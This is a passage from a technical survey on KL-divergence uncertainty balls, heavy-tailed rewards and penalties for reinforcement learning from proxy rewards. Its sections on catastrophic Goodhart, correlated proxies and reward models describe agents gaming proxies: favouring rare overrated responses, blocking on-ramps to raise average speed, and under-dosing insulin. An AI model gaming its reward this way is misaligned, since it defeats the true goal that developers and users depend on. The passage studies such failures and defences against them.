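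A shrinking radius also weakens the case for KL divergence. Van Parys and colleagues discuss two other standards of optimality, proposed by Gupta and by Lam, in which the ball shrinks to a point as data accumulate. Under both, a chi-squared ball of the right size does as well as a KL ball. KL divergence is uniquely best only when the probability of disappointment must fall exponentially as the sample grows.

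Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, study a shrinking radius when each observation depends on the one before. With d possible states and n observations, they prove that the worst-case prediction converges to the true expected loss if the radius goes to zero while staying at or above d/n. With a fixed radius, the prediction generally remains pessimistic even with unlimited data. This pessimism is a defect if sampling error is the only concern, but the decision-maker wants it if the distribution may shift.

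### Which distribution comes first

The ball in Van Parys and colleagues' theorem limits KL(P||Q), where P is the observed distribution, whereas the earlier sections, like Hu and Hong, limit KL(Q||P). With the order reversed, the worst-case distribution is no longer an exponential tilt.

The derivation follows the same steps as before. The adversary minimizes E_Q[r] subject to E_P[log(P/Q)] ≤ ρ. Attach a multiplier λ to this constraint and a multiplier a to the condition that Q sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(x) to zero gives r(x) − λP(x)/Q(x) − a = 0, so

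Q(x) = λP(x) / (r(x) − a).

Here a lies below every reward that has positive probability under P. The radius determines a, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights are reciprocals because Q now appears inside a logarithm, whose derivative is 1/Q. Reversing the agent's penalty had the same effect in the previous section, where the optimal policy became a reciprocal of c − r(a).

For the project at ρ = 0.1, a is about −0.39 and λ is about 1.11. The adversary multiplies the probability of failure by 2.82 and that of success by 0.80, which lowers the success rate to 0.718. The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of failure by only 2.57.

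| Radius ρ (nats) | Worst case with KL(Q\|\|P) ≤ ρ | Worst case with KL(P\|\|Q) ≤ ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| 0.1 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.425 |
| 2.303 | 0 | 0.054 |

At small radii the order of the arguments in the KL term hardly matters. Van Parys and colleagues show that the reversed ball has the same leading deduction, √(2ρ) standard deviations. The next term in the expansion of the reciprocal formula, which involves the third moment, is twice as large as the exponential tilt's, so the reversed ball is more pessimistic about a project that usually succeeds. At large radii the reversed ball is less pessimistic because it never contains certain failure, since KL(P||Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has already occurred.

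However, distributions in the reversed ball can give positive probability to outcomes that have never happened. Suppose the project succeeded in all 30 trials. With KL(Q||P), the ball contains only P at every finite radius, so the worst case is certain success. With KL(P||Q) and a radius of 0.1, the ball contains success rates down to exp(−0.1), or 0.905. A project with that success rate would succeed in all 30 trials 5 percent of the time, so it would be rash to rule that rate out.

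In general, a distribution Q lies in the reversed ball exactly when the data are at least exp(−nρ) times as likely under Q as under P. For 30 observations and a radius of 0.1, this threshold is about one twentieth. The reversed order suits sampling error because the relevant alternatives are the distributions that could plausibly have produced the data.

Under distribution shift, the alternative distributions need not have produced the data, so the likelihood of past observations doesn't help decide which of them to include in the KL ball. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either order of the distributions in the KL term. It also doesn't justify the usual penalty on an agent's policy, KL(π||π0), which puts the new distribution first. That penalty needs a separate justification, such as the guarantee for a proxy reward.

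### Generalization bounds from worst-case reasoning

Robustness and generalization bounds are not always rival explanations. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a generalization bound from DRO itself. Let x̂ be the option that DRO chooses and x* the option with the highest true expected reward. If the true distribution lies in the set that DRO considers, then

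true reward of x̂ ≥ worst case of x̂ ≥ worst case of x*.

The left inequality holds because the worst case is a minimum over a set that includes the true distribution, and the right one holds because x̂ maximizes the worst-case reward. The true reward of x̂ therefore falls short of that of the best option, x*, by at most the difference between the true reward of x* and its worst case. Zeng and Lam's theorem adds the probability that the true distribution lies outside the set.

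The shortfall depends only on the best option, x*. If x* has a fixed reward, the shortfall is zero. For an uncertain outcome with three possible values, a reversed KL ball of radius 3/n contains the true distribution about 95 percent of the time. With 1,000 observations and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the reward of x*, the shortfall is then at most about 0.05, regardless of the number of options. The usual analysis of picking the option with the highest observed average has to bound the overestimate for every option, since any of them could be picked, so its bound gets worse as the options become more numerous or varied.

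The difficulty is now in making the set large enough to contain the entire true distribution. For an outcome with 100 possible values, the radius has to be about 62/n instead of 3/n. For a continuous outcome, no ball defined by KL(Q||P) around the observed data is large enough, because every distribution in it is limited to the values already observed. Zeng and Lam use a different distance for their main case, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions and works better in high dimensions.

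The result supports using worst-case reasoning to generalize, but the proof would work for any set that contains the truth, so it gives no particular reason to use KL divergence or to keep an agent near a reference policy.

### Sampling error and shift in one bound

A decision-maker can face sampling error and distribution shift at once. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) train robots on n sampled environments and want a guarantee for new ones. They choose a distribution Q over control policies, compare it with a prior ν, and assume that the test environments come from a distribution within B nats of the training distribution. Each run has a cost C between 0 and 1.

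They apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the environments, then use a PAC-Bayes bound for the average of exp(C), which they can observe only on the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost in the test environments is at most

B + log( Ê[exp(C)] + (e − 1)·√((KL(Q||ν) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)) ),

where Ê averages over the training environments and the policies drawn from Q. The bound contains a KL divergence between distributions over policies, which it divides by n, and a limit B on the KL divergence between distributions over environments, which it doesn't.

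In one experiment, a simulated vehicle with a depth sensor steers around cylinders, and each collision counts as a loss of 1. The test cylinders' average radius is 0.11 meters larger than that of the training cylinders, a shift of 0.0819 nats.

| Training environments | Ordinary bound, no shift | Robust bound | Measured cost after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 |
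| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 |

By 5,000 environments, the additional data has tightened the ordinary bound to below the cost that the vehicle incurs after the shift, so the bound no longer holds there. The robust bound stays valid but can't approach the measured cost. A shift of 0.0819 nats could raise the true cost from about 0.055 to about 0.17, so the robust bound would level off at about 0.17 even with unlimited data.

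Majumdar and colleagues compute the robust bounds in the table with a tighter calculation that uses two KL constraints in opposite directions. The constraint for sampling error puts the observed cost first and the true cost second, as in Van Parys and colleagues' ball. The constraint for distribution shift puts the test distribution first and the training distribution second, as in the ball that leads to an exponential tilt.

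The robust bound changes the guarantee the engineers can give, but in this experiment it gives no reason to choose different policies. When every cost is 0 or 1, exp(C) equals 1 + (e − 1)C. The expression inside the logarithm is then 1 plus (e − 1) times the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound that they minimize in training, so the same Q minimizes both. As in the earlier result, a common radius does not change the ranking of options with payoffs of 0 or 1. Consistent with this, policies trained directly on the larger cylinders also had a cost of about 0.08.

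Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the earlier bound adds the same constant for shift for every policy. This is effectively true for 0/1 costs, but with graded costs the average of exp(C) penalizes policies whose cost varies, so the objection is somewhat too strong. The paper instead measures shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A shift of at most w can raise the expected loss of a controller K by at most w·L(K), where L(K) is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the disturbance. Its bound is the sum of the observed loss, the average of w·L(K) over the chosen controllers, and a PAC-Bayes term. Only the PAC-Bayes term contains a KL divergence, and that term shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

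Because L(K) differs between controllers, protecting against shift now affects which controllers are best. In a simulated control problem with ten time steps, Herceg and Antunes shift the average disturbance by at most w = 0.08. This allows a large shift, since the whole disturbance vector has a typical length of about 0.09. The ordinary bound fails at every sample size they try, while the robust bound holds, and the robust controllers also have lower losses after the shift.

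In both experiments the researchers created the shift themselves and knew that it lay within the radius. An engineer preparing a robot for real use would have to get B or w from another source, because a larger training sample from the same environments can't provide it.

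## Where the guarantee fails: heavy tails and unseen outcomes

Even when the size of the shift is known, a KL ball gives no guarantee if the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that E_P[exp(s·loss)] is infinite for every positive s. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so this condition concerns the lower tail of the rewards. Hu and Hong prove that the worst-case expected loss over the ball is infinite if the loss is heavy-tailed, however small the radius, and finite if it is light-tailed. In the light-tailed case, the dual formula gives a finite bound.

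### A small weight on an extreme event

Suppose a loss exceeds a large value x with probability p under P. The adversary draws from P with probability 1 − ε, and only from P's losses above x with probability ε. The distribution restricted to those losses has KL divergence log(1/p) from P, in nats. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from P is at most ε·log(1/p). A radius ρ therefore allows ε = ρ/log(1/p), which raises the expected loss by roughly εx or more. For fixed ρ, this lower bound is proportional to x and shrinks only as 1/log(1/p) as such losses become rarer.

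Take losses of at least 1 whose tail falls as p = x^(−2), so that the mean is 2, and a radius of 0.01 nats:

| Size x | Probability p under P | Weight ε | Expected loss rises by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−4) | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−8) | 0.00054 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−12) | 0.00036 | 360 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00024 | 240,000 |

By the standard used earlier, it would take about 300 observations to tell a distribution at this radius from P.

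The argument works for every heavy tail. If the expected exponential of the loss is infinite at every positive rate, then for any rate a > 0 there are arbitrarily large x with p above exp(−ax). For those x, log(1/p) is less than ax, so εx is more than ρ/a, which grows without limit as a shrinks. If the tail falls as exp(−x), the same mixture raises the expected loss by only ρ at every x. Exponential decay is the boundary between the two cases, so the guarantee can fail even for a distribution with a finite mean, variance and higher moments. For example, a standard lognormal loss has a mean of about 1.6, and mixing in an event of size 1,000,000 raises the mean by about 100 at the same radius.

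*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) points out that a KL ball around a power-law distribution with a finite mean can contain distributions with an infinite mean. In one example, mixing in 3 percent of a distribution whose tail falls as 1/x makes the mean infinite, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats.

Software can hide the problem by replacing the expectation in the dual with an average over draws from P, because that average is always finite. With the tail above, the largest of 10,000 draws is typically around 100, and a loss of 1,000,000 typically appears only with about a trillion draws. The estimated worst case therefore keeps rising as the engineer adds draws, so a steady rise is a reason to suspect a heavy tail.

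Hu and Hong extend the result to other distances bounded above by a function of KL divergence, including the Hellinger and total variation distances. For example, a total variation ball of radius d contains a KL ball of radius 2d², so its worst case is also infinite. The worst case over a chi-squared ball, however, is finite as long as the variance is finite.

If rewards are bounded below, the entropic value stays finite even when good outcomes have a heavy tail, because exp(−r/λ) is bounded above. An agent that tilts toward high reward uses exp(r/λ) instead, so a heavy tail of good outcomes can make its value infinite.

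### Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy reward

As before, U is the proxy reward and V is the true reward. If U is heavy-tailed under π0, then E_π0[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every β, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. If the error U − V is heavy-tailed, the error term in the guarantee for a proxy reward is also infinite, so the guarantee is vacuous at any penalty strength.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more specifically that for a heavy-tailed proxy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. They use the mixture again. The policy takes actions with proxy rewards above t with total probability c/t, which adds about c or more to the expected proxy reward. The divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the probability of such actions under π0, and for a heavy tail this goes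 to zero as t grows.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from π0 approaches zero earns no more true reward than π0 in the limit. Such a policy has an enormous proxy reward and almost no penalty, but is no more useful than π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models, because a developer can reweight complete responses by their reward and then compute the probability of each next token.

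(A model with a limit on length can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat them as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to that point.)

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Suppose π0 gives one flawed response with probability one in a billion, the proxy scores it 10,000, and everything else scores about 0. Giving that response 1 percent of the time adds 100 to the proxy reward and raises the KL divergence to only 0.15 nats. Giving it every time adds 10,000 and raises the divergence to 20.7 nats, so at β = 1 the optimal agent gives it virtually every time, and the agent's true reward is essentially that response's true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together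 than the divergence is to shrink. They expect true reward to stay near its original level when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the agent then gains more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

A reader of *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presented the result, objected that an agent usually has to try an extreme response during training to learn it, so developers could spot its reward as an outlier. The post had called such a policy impossible to distinguish from π0 by its actions, and its writers changed "impossible" to "difficult". They remained worried about future training methods whose inner workings people can't inspect. The objection seems right for current methods. A response with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear in a million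 samples unless training first makes it more common, which gives developers some chance to notice.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The error term cancels because of independence, as in the earlier case, so tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by the true reward would. The averages must stay finite as β falls, which requires tails lighter than any exponential. If the tail of U falls only as exp(−x), no optimal policy exists at β = 1 or below.

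Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate independence, and that obvious ways of weakening the assumption fail. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. But very high scores come almost entirely from actions with large errors, so selecting for them can't push the true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since within that range a higher V makes a high score easier to reach.)

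The distinction between heavy and light tails also matters without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. With independent errors and suitable conditions on the tails, the true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises if the errors are light-tailed, but returns to its ordinary average if they are heavy-tailed. When a sum of two independent quantities is very large, it is usually because the heavier-tailed one is extreme. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure hurts the goal.

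A lighter-tailed error isn't always safer when the error and the true goal are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low. Optimizing the measure drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

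Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, which infers the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest observations. The smaller model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the chat model's text, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

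A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about exp(−1340). Using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in Starling, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why language models in other experiments got worse by the true standard as training on a proxy continued. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between the error and the true reward.

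Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the rewards heavy-tailed themselves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward whose magnitude they raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign, which stretches the tails without changing the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from π0, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which weigh large ratios π/π0 more heavily, the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off.

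The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1, but a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 when raised to the eighth power, and a penalty of a few nats is tiny by comparison. The Rényi divergences they used are also never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a second model to attack it with arbitrary token sequences, including nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The theorem concerns responses drawn from π0, but these came from a policy under training. Still, the result suggests that scores on ordinary text can look light-tailed even when an adversarial search would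 find extreme ones.

### Outcomes that the nominal distribution rules out

Heavy tails make the KL ball too large to be useful. The ball also contains only reweightings of P, so it cannot account for outcomes to which P gives zero probability. A planner who takes P from 50 years of flood records, with no flood above 4 meters, would prepare for more frequent 4-meter floods but not for a 5-meter flood.

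Adding a small probability for the missing outcome fixes this, and the exact number matters less than one might expect. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise an event's probability from one in a million to about 1.2 percent, and from one in a trillion to about 0.5 percent. It can't raise a probability of zero. But the planner has to think of the event and say how bad it would be before including it.

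The reversed ball, which limits KL(P||Q), allows outcomes that nobody specified in advance. The adversary can move a share 1 − exp(−ρ) of the probability, or 9.5 percent when the radius ρ is 0.1, to any outcome. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that this share doesn't depend on how extreme the outcome is. If the largest conceivable loss is 1,000,000, the worst-case expected loss is at least 95,000, even if every observed loss was below 10.

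For an agent, the corresponding restriction is partly an advantage, because the penalty KL(π||π0) rules out actions that π0 never takes, and usually nobody has checked the reward for those actions. A language model gives almost every response some positive probability, so in practice the penalty only limits how much more likely a response can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response that π0 gives once in a billion times can't become more common than about once in 45,000.

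*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives evidence that the KL penalty substitutes for pessimism in the reward model. Policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with the penalty than without it, but once the reward model had been fine-tuned to be pessimistic, policies did better without the penalty.

Staying near π0 doesn't help when the world changes by itself. Suppose a shop's chatbot has learned to tell customers that they have 30 days to return a purchase, and the shop then shortens the period to 14. The chatbot's answer is now wrong, even if its KL divergence from π0 is zero. A stronger penalty would only make the old answer harder to unlearn. In DRO, an engineer can add a missing outcome to P, but KL(π||π0) contains no distribution of outcomes to extend.

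### Limits on likelihood ratios

Hu and Hong suggest fixing the KL ball by also limiting the ratio Q/P. If no outcome can be more than K times as likely under Q as under P, and losses are never negative, the worst-case expected loss is at most K times the nominal one. For the tail x^(−2), with a nominal mean of 2, a limit of K = 2 keeps the worst case at or below 2.83, the average of the worse half of the losses. Hu and Hong's preliminary work suggests that computing the worst case may then require simulation, which would remove some of the simplicity that makes KL divergence attractive.

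More seriously, the limit excludes the errors that matter most when losses are heavy-tailed. With few extreme events in the data, an estimate of their probability can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and K = 2 gives no protection against an error that large. Setting K = 100 allows for it, but makes the bound on the expected loss 50 times larger.

For an agent, the same limit is π ≤ K·π0. *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* recommends it for heavy-tailed errors and compares it to quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of π0's actions. Under this limit, the expected value of any nonnegative harm is at most K times its expected value under π0. Choosing the best of n responses sampled from π0 satisfies the limit with K = n, since no response can become more than n times as likely.

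Earlier, an agent faced a neutral action, a good one and a rare disaster that the proxy overrated. A quantilizer gives these results:

| Limit K | Chance of the disaster | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −10 |

In this example, no KL-penalized policy earns more than about 0.75. The example favors the quantilizer because π0 already takes the good action half the time, so doubling that probability is enough. If π0 took the good action once in a thousand times, K = 2 would raise that only to two in a thousand. The limit restricts real improvements as much as errors, and the developer has to choose K without knowing whether the top-scoring actions are improvements or errors.

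### Caps on rewards

Capping the proxy reward also removes the infinite error term, as long as the true reward doesn't have a heavy lower tail. To keep an overrated response rare, the cap has to be well below β·log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under π0. For the response that π0 gives once in a billion times and the proxy scores at 10,000, a cap of 10 at β = 1 holds the probability to about 0.00002, but with a cap of 30 the agent still gives it almost every time.

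Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself make the reward wrong. Their example is a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the agent would treat all gains beyond the cap alike, and likewise all losses. Suppose a strategy earns 3 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other. Its true average is about −7, but with rewards limited to the range from −10 to 10, its average appears to be about 2.9. Capping only the gains avoids this mistake and is enough to control an agent's tilt toward high reward, but the agent would still ignore the difference between a large gain and a very large one.

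A cap does not correct errors of ordinary size. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a two-point example, with no tail, in which KL-penalized training on a seemingly predictive reward lowers the true rate of acceptable responses.

Statisticians cap observations for a related reason, to keep a single lucky draw from ruining the sample average. Suppose a project's payoffs are never negative but occasionally enormous, and a decision-maker wants an estimate of the average payoff that is rarely too high. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2025) shows that subtracting a fixed margin from the sample average helps little. If the tail falls as x^(−3), the chance of overestimating the mean shrinks only as 1/n², where n is the sample size. Capping each payoff at a level that rises with n gives much better protection, but choosing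 the level requires a known bound on a quantity such as the average squared payoff.

The reversed KL ball around the data needs no such bound. Van Parys and Zwart extend the earlier optimality theorem for this ball to heavy-tailed rewards that have a lower limit, with a slight adjustment to the radius. They expect rewards with heavy tails in both directions to require an assumption about the moments.

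### Balls that allow new outcomes

A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that the adversary can move probability. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends such balls for rare events, because at any positive radius they include distributions that give some probability to any outcome at a finite distance. The mixture argument also no longer works if the loss grows in proportion to distance, because moving a weight ε by a distance x uses up εx of the radius. If the loss grows by one unit per unit of distance, a radius of 0.01 lets the adversary raise the expected loss by at most 0.01, whether the event has size 100 or 1,000,000.

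This protection depends on how fast the loss grows. If the loss grows as the square of the distance, a radius w still allows a weight of w/x at distance x, and the expected loss rises by about w·x, which grows without limit as x increases. Gao and Kleywegt show how the growth rate determines whether a worst-case distribution exists. Using a version of the distance based on squared movement makes the worst case finite again for quadratic losses.

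KL divergence compares the probability of each outcome separately, so it doesn't measure how similar the outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with the gray levels of a photograph, where neighboring levels look alike. A poor camera records an image with too little contrast. The KL divergence from the recorded distribution of gray levels is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for a version too dark to make out, so any KL ball that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true image, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

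Wasserstein balls are a poor defense against lucky outliers in the data. Van Parys and Zwart point out that for payoffs that are never negative, the worst case over a ball of radius w is the sample average minus w, or zero if that is negative, so this method has the same weakness as subtracting a fixed margin. A Wasserstein ball also requires a meaningful distance between outcomes. Floods can be compared in meters and photographs by their gray levels, but it is much harder to say how far a change in a shop's returns policy is from the situations its chatbot was trained on.

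## Other models of reward error, the penalties they imply and how they perform

The guarantee behind the KL penalty requires the exponential of the proxy's error to have a finite average, which it doesn't when the errors are heavy-tailed. A limit on the variance of the errors is easier to satisfy, and it implies a different penalty.

### Errors with bounded variance

As before, U is the proxy reward, V is the true reward and Δ = U − V is the error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy π0. Moving from π0 to another policy π changes the average error by

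E_π[Δ] − E_π0[Δ] = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)·(Δ − E_π0[Δ])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' average squares. The average square of the first factor is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π||π0), and that of the second is σ². Therefore

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − E_π0[Δ] − σ·√χ²(π||π0).

The average error under π0 is the same for every π, so the policy with the highest guaranteed reward maximizes the proxy reward minus σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The bound is exact when the error is a constant plus a positive multiple of π/π0. With a KL penalty, the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of π/π0.

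The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for policies that favor rare responses. In the earlier example, the proxy scores a one-in-a-billion response at 10,000, and a policy that gives this response 1 percent of the time gains 100 in proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. For that policy, √χ² is about 316 and σ is about 0.316, so the chi-squared penalty σ√χ² is about 100, which cancels the gain.

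It also does better in the example with a neutral action, a good action and a rare disaster, where the proxy overrates the disaster by 12. The error has a standard deviation of 0.38. With this as the coefficient, the agent takes the good action 99.5 percent of the time and earns 0.95, with a guarantee of 0.61. No KL-penalized policy earns more than about 0.75, and the best KL guarantee is about 0.49.

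A developer has to choose β but can try to measure σ, which is a property of the errors. In this example, the agent still earns 0.92 if the developer estimates σ at half its true value. If the estimate is a tenth of the true value, the agent earns about 0.45, slightly less than the 0.49 that π0 earns. If a sample from π0 contains no disaster, the estimated σ is zero and the penalty disappears.

### Correlated proxies

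*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reaches the same penalty by defining what makes a proxy reasonable. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but a policy that maximizes it learns to block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and keeps waiting cars from joining it.

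A high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. In the disaster example, r is 0.78, yet an agent that maximizes the proxy always chooses the disaster.

To derive the penalty, rescale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under π0, and call them u (proxy) and v (true). The quantity u − r·v then has variance 1 − r², and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

E_π[v] ≥ (1/r)·( E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√χ²(π||π0) ).

A better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty, and a perfectly correlated one needs none.

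For a single decision, tilting linearly in the proxy also improves the true reward whenever the two are positively correlated. Let π(a) = π0(a)·(1 + c·u(a)), with c > 0 small enough to keep every probability nonnegative. The average of u·v under π0 is r, so this policy raises the true reward by exactly c·r standard deviations. In the disaster example it earns up to 0.96. An exponential tilt is close to this linear one when β is large, so a strong enough KL penalty also guarantees some improvement. At smaller β, the exponential tilt gives the highest scores far more weight than the linear one does.

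When decisions extend over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the divergence between their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the two policies' actions in the same situation. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, so that its actions stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for correlated proxies, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

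This is consistent with the earlier guarantee for whole trajectories, which added up the KL penalties over all steps. That guarantee assumes a limit on the exponential average of the total error, which is a stricter assumption than a correlation at individual steps. Small divergences also accumulate, so 0.01 nats per step comes to 10 nats over 1,000 steps.

The algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimates the divergence from that network's output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

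| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

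The experiments support penalizing visits more clearly than they support replacing KL divergence with chi-squared. Penalizing visits works better than penalizing actions in four of the five environments. In the fifth, a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The choice between chi-squared and KL usually matters less. When the penalty is on actions, chi-squared does better in only two of the five environments, and its lead of 0.13 for the language model is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

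### The worst reward with a given correlation

The bound for correlated proxies is looser than it has to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Any such reward, once rescaled, has the form

v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·z,

where z has mean zero and variance one under π0 and is uncorrelated with u. The adversary controls only z. Because z is uncorrelated with u, the part of the policy shift that follows the proxy can't hurt the agent, and the worst case is

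r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√( χ²(π||π0) − E_π[u]² ).

With r = 0.8, a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations, the exact worst case is an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. Both formulas guarantee an improvement exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²)·√χ². The size of the guaranteed improvement differs, however, and so does the policy that maximizes it.

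Liu and colleagues test their method, Max-Min, in the same five environments, mainly against ORPO. Max-Min has the best worst-case return and a competitive true reward. But Max-Min is trained for the same worst case that this comparison measures, so its lead mostly confirms that the training worked, as in Eysenbach and Levine's experiment on reward robustness. A more informative test fixes the trained policies and scores them on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Max-Min has the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

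Part of the improvement comes from better estimation. ORPO's discriminator gets few training updates, and its policies sometimes visit situations that the base policy never reaches, where a correlation gives no information about the true reward. Training the discriminator longer reduces those visits and improves ORPO's worst case too.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This narrows the adversary's options and shows which weights would hurt a policy most. This version's advantage declines when the true reward depends on a feature that is not among them.

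The developer doesn't know the correlation r. Liu and colleagues try several values and keep the one whose policy has the best worst-case return, which is r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Is KL too weak to prevent overoptimization?

Overoptimization is a decline in the true quality of a model's responses while the proxy reward keeps rising. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent it when the reward model is fitted to a fixed set of comparisons between responses drawn from π0. Such a reward model is accurate on average for π0's responses. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, its average error under π is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error under π0, so a small chi-squared divergence keeps it accurate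 on average for π's responses too. But a policy can have a small KL divergence from π0 and an enormous chi-squared divergence.

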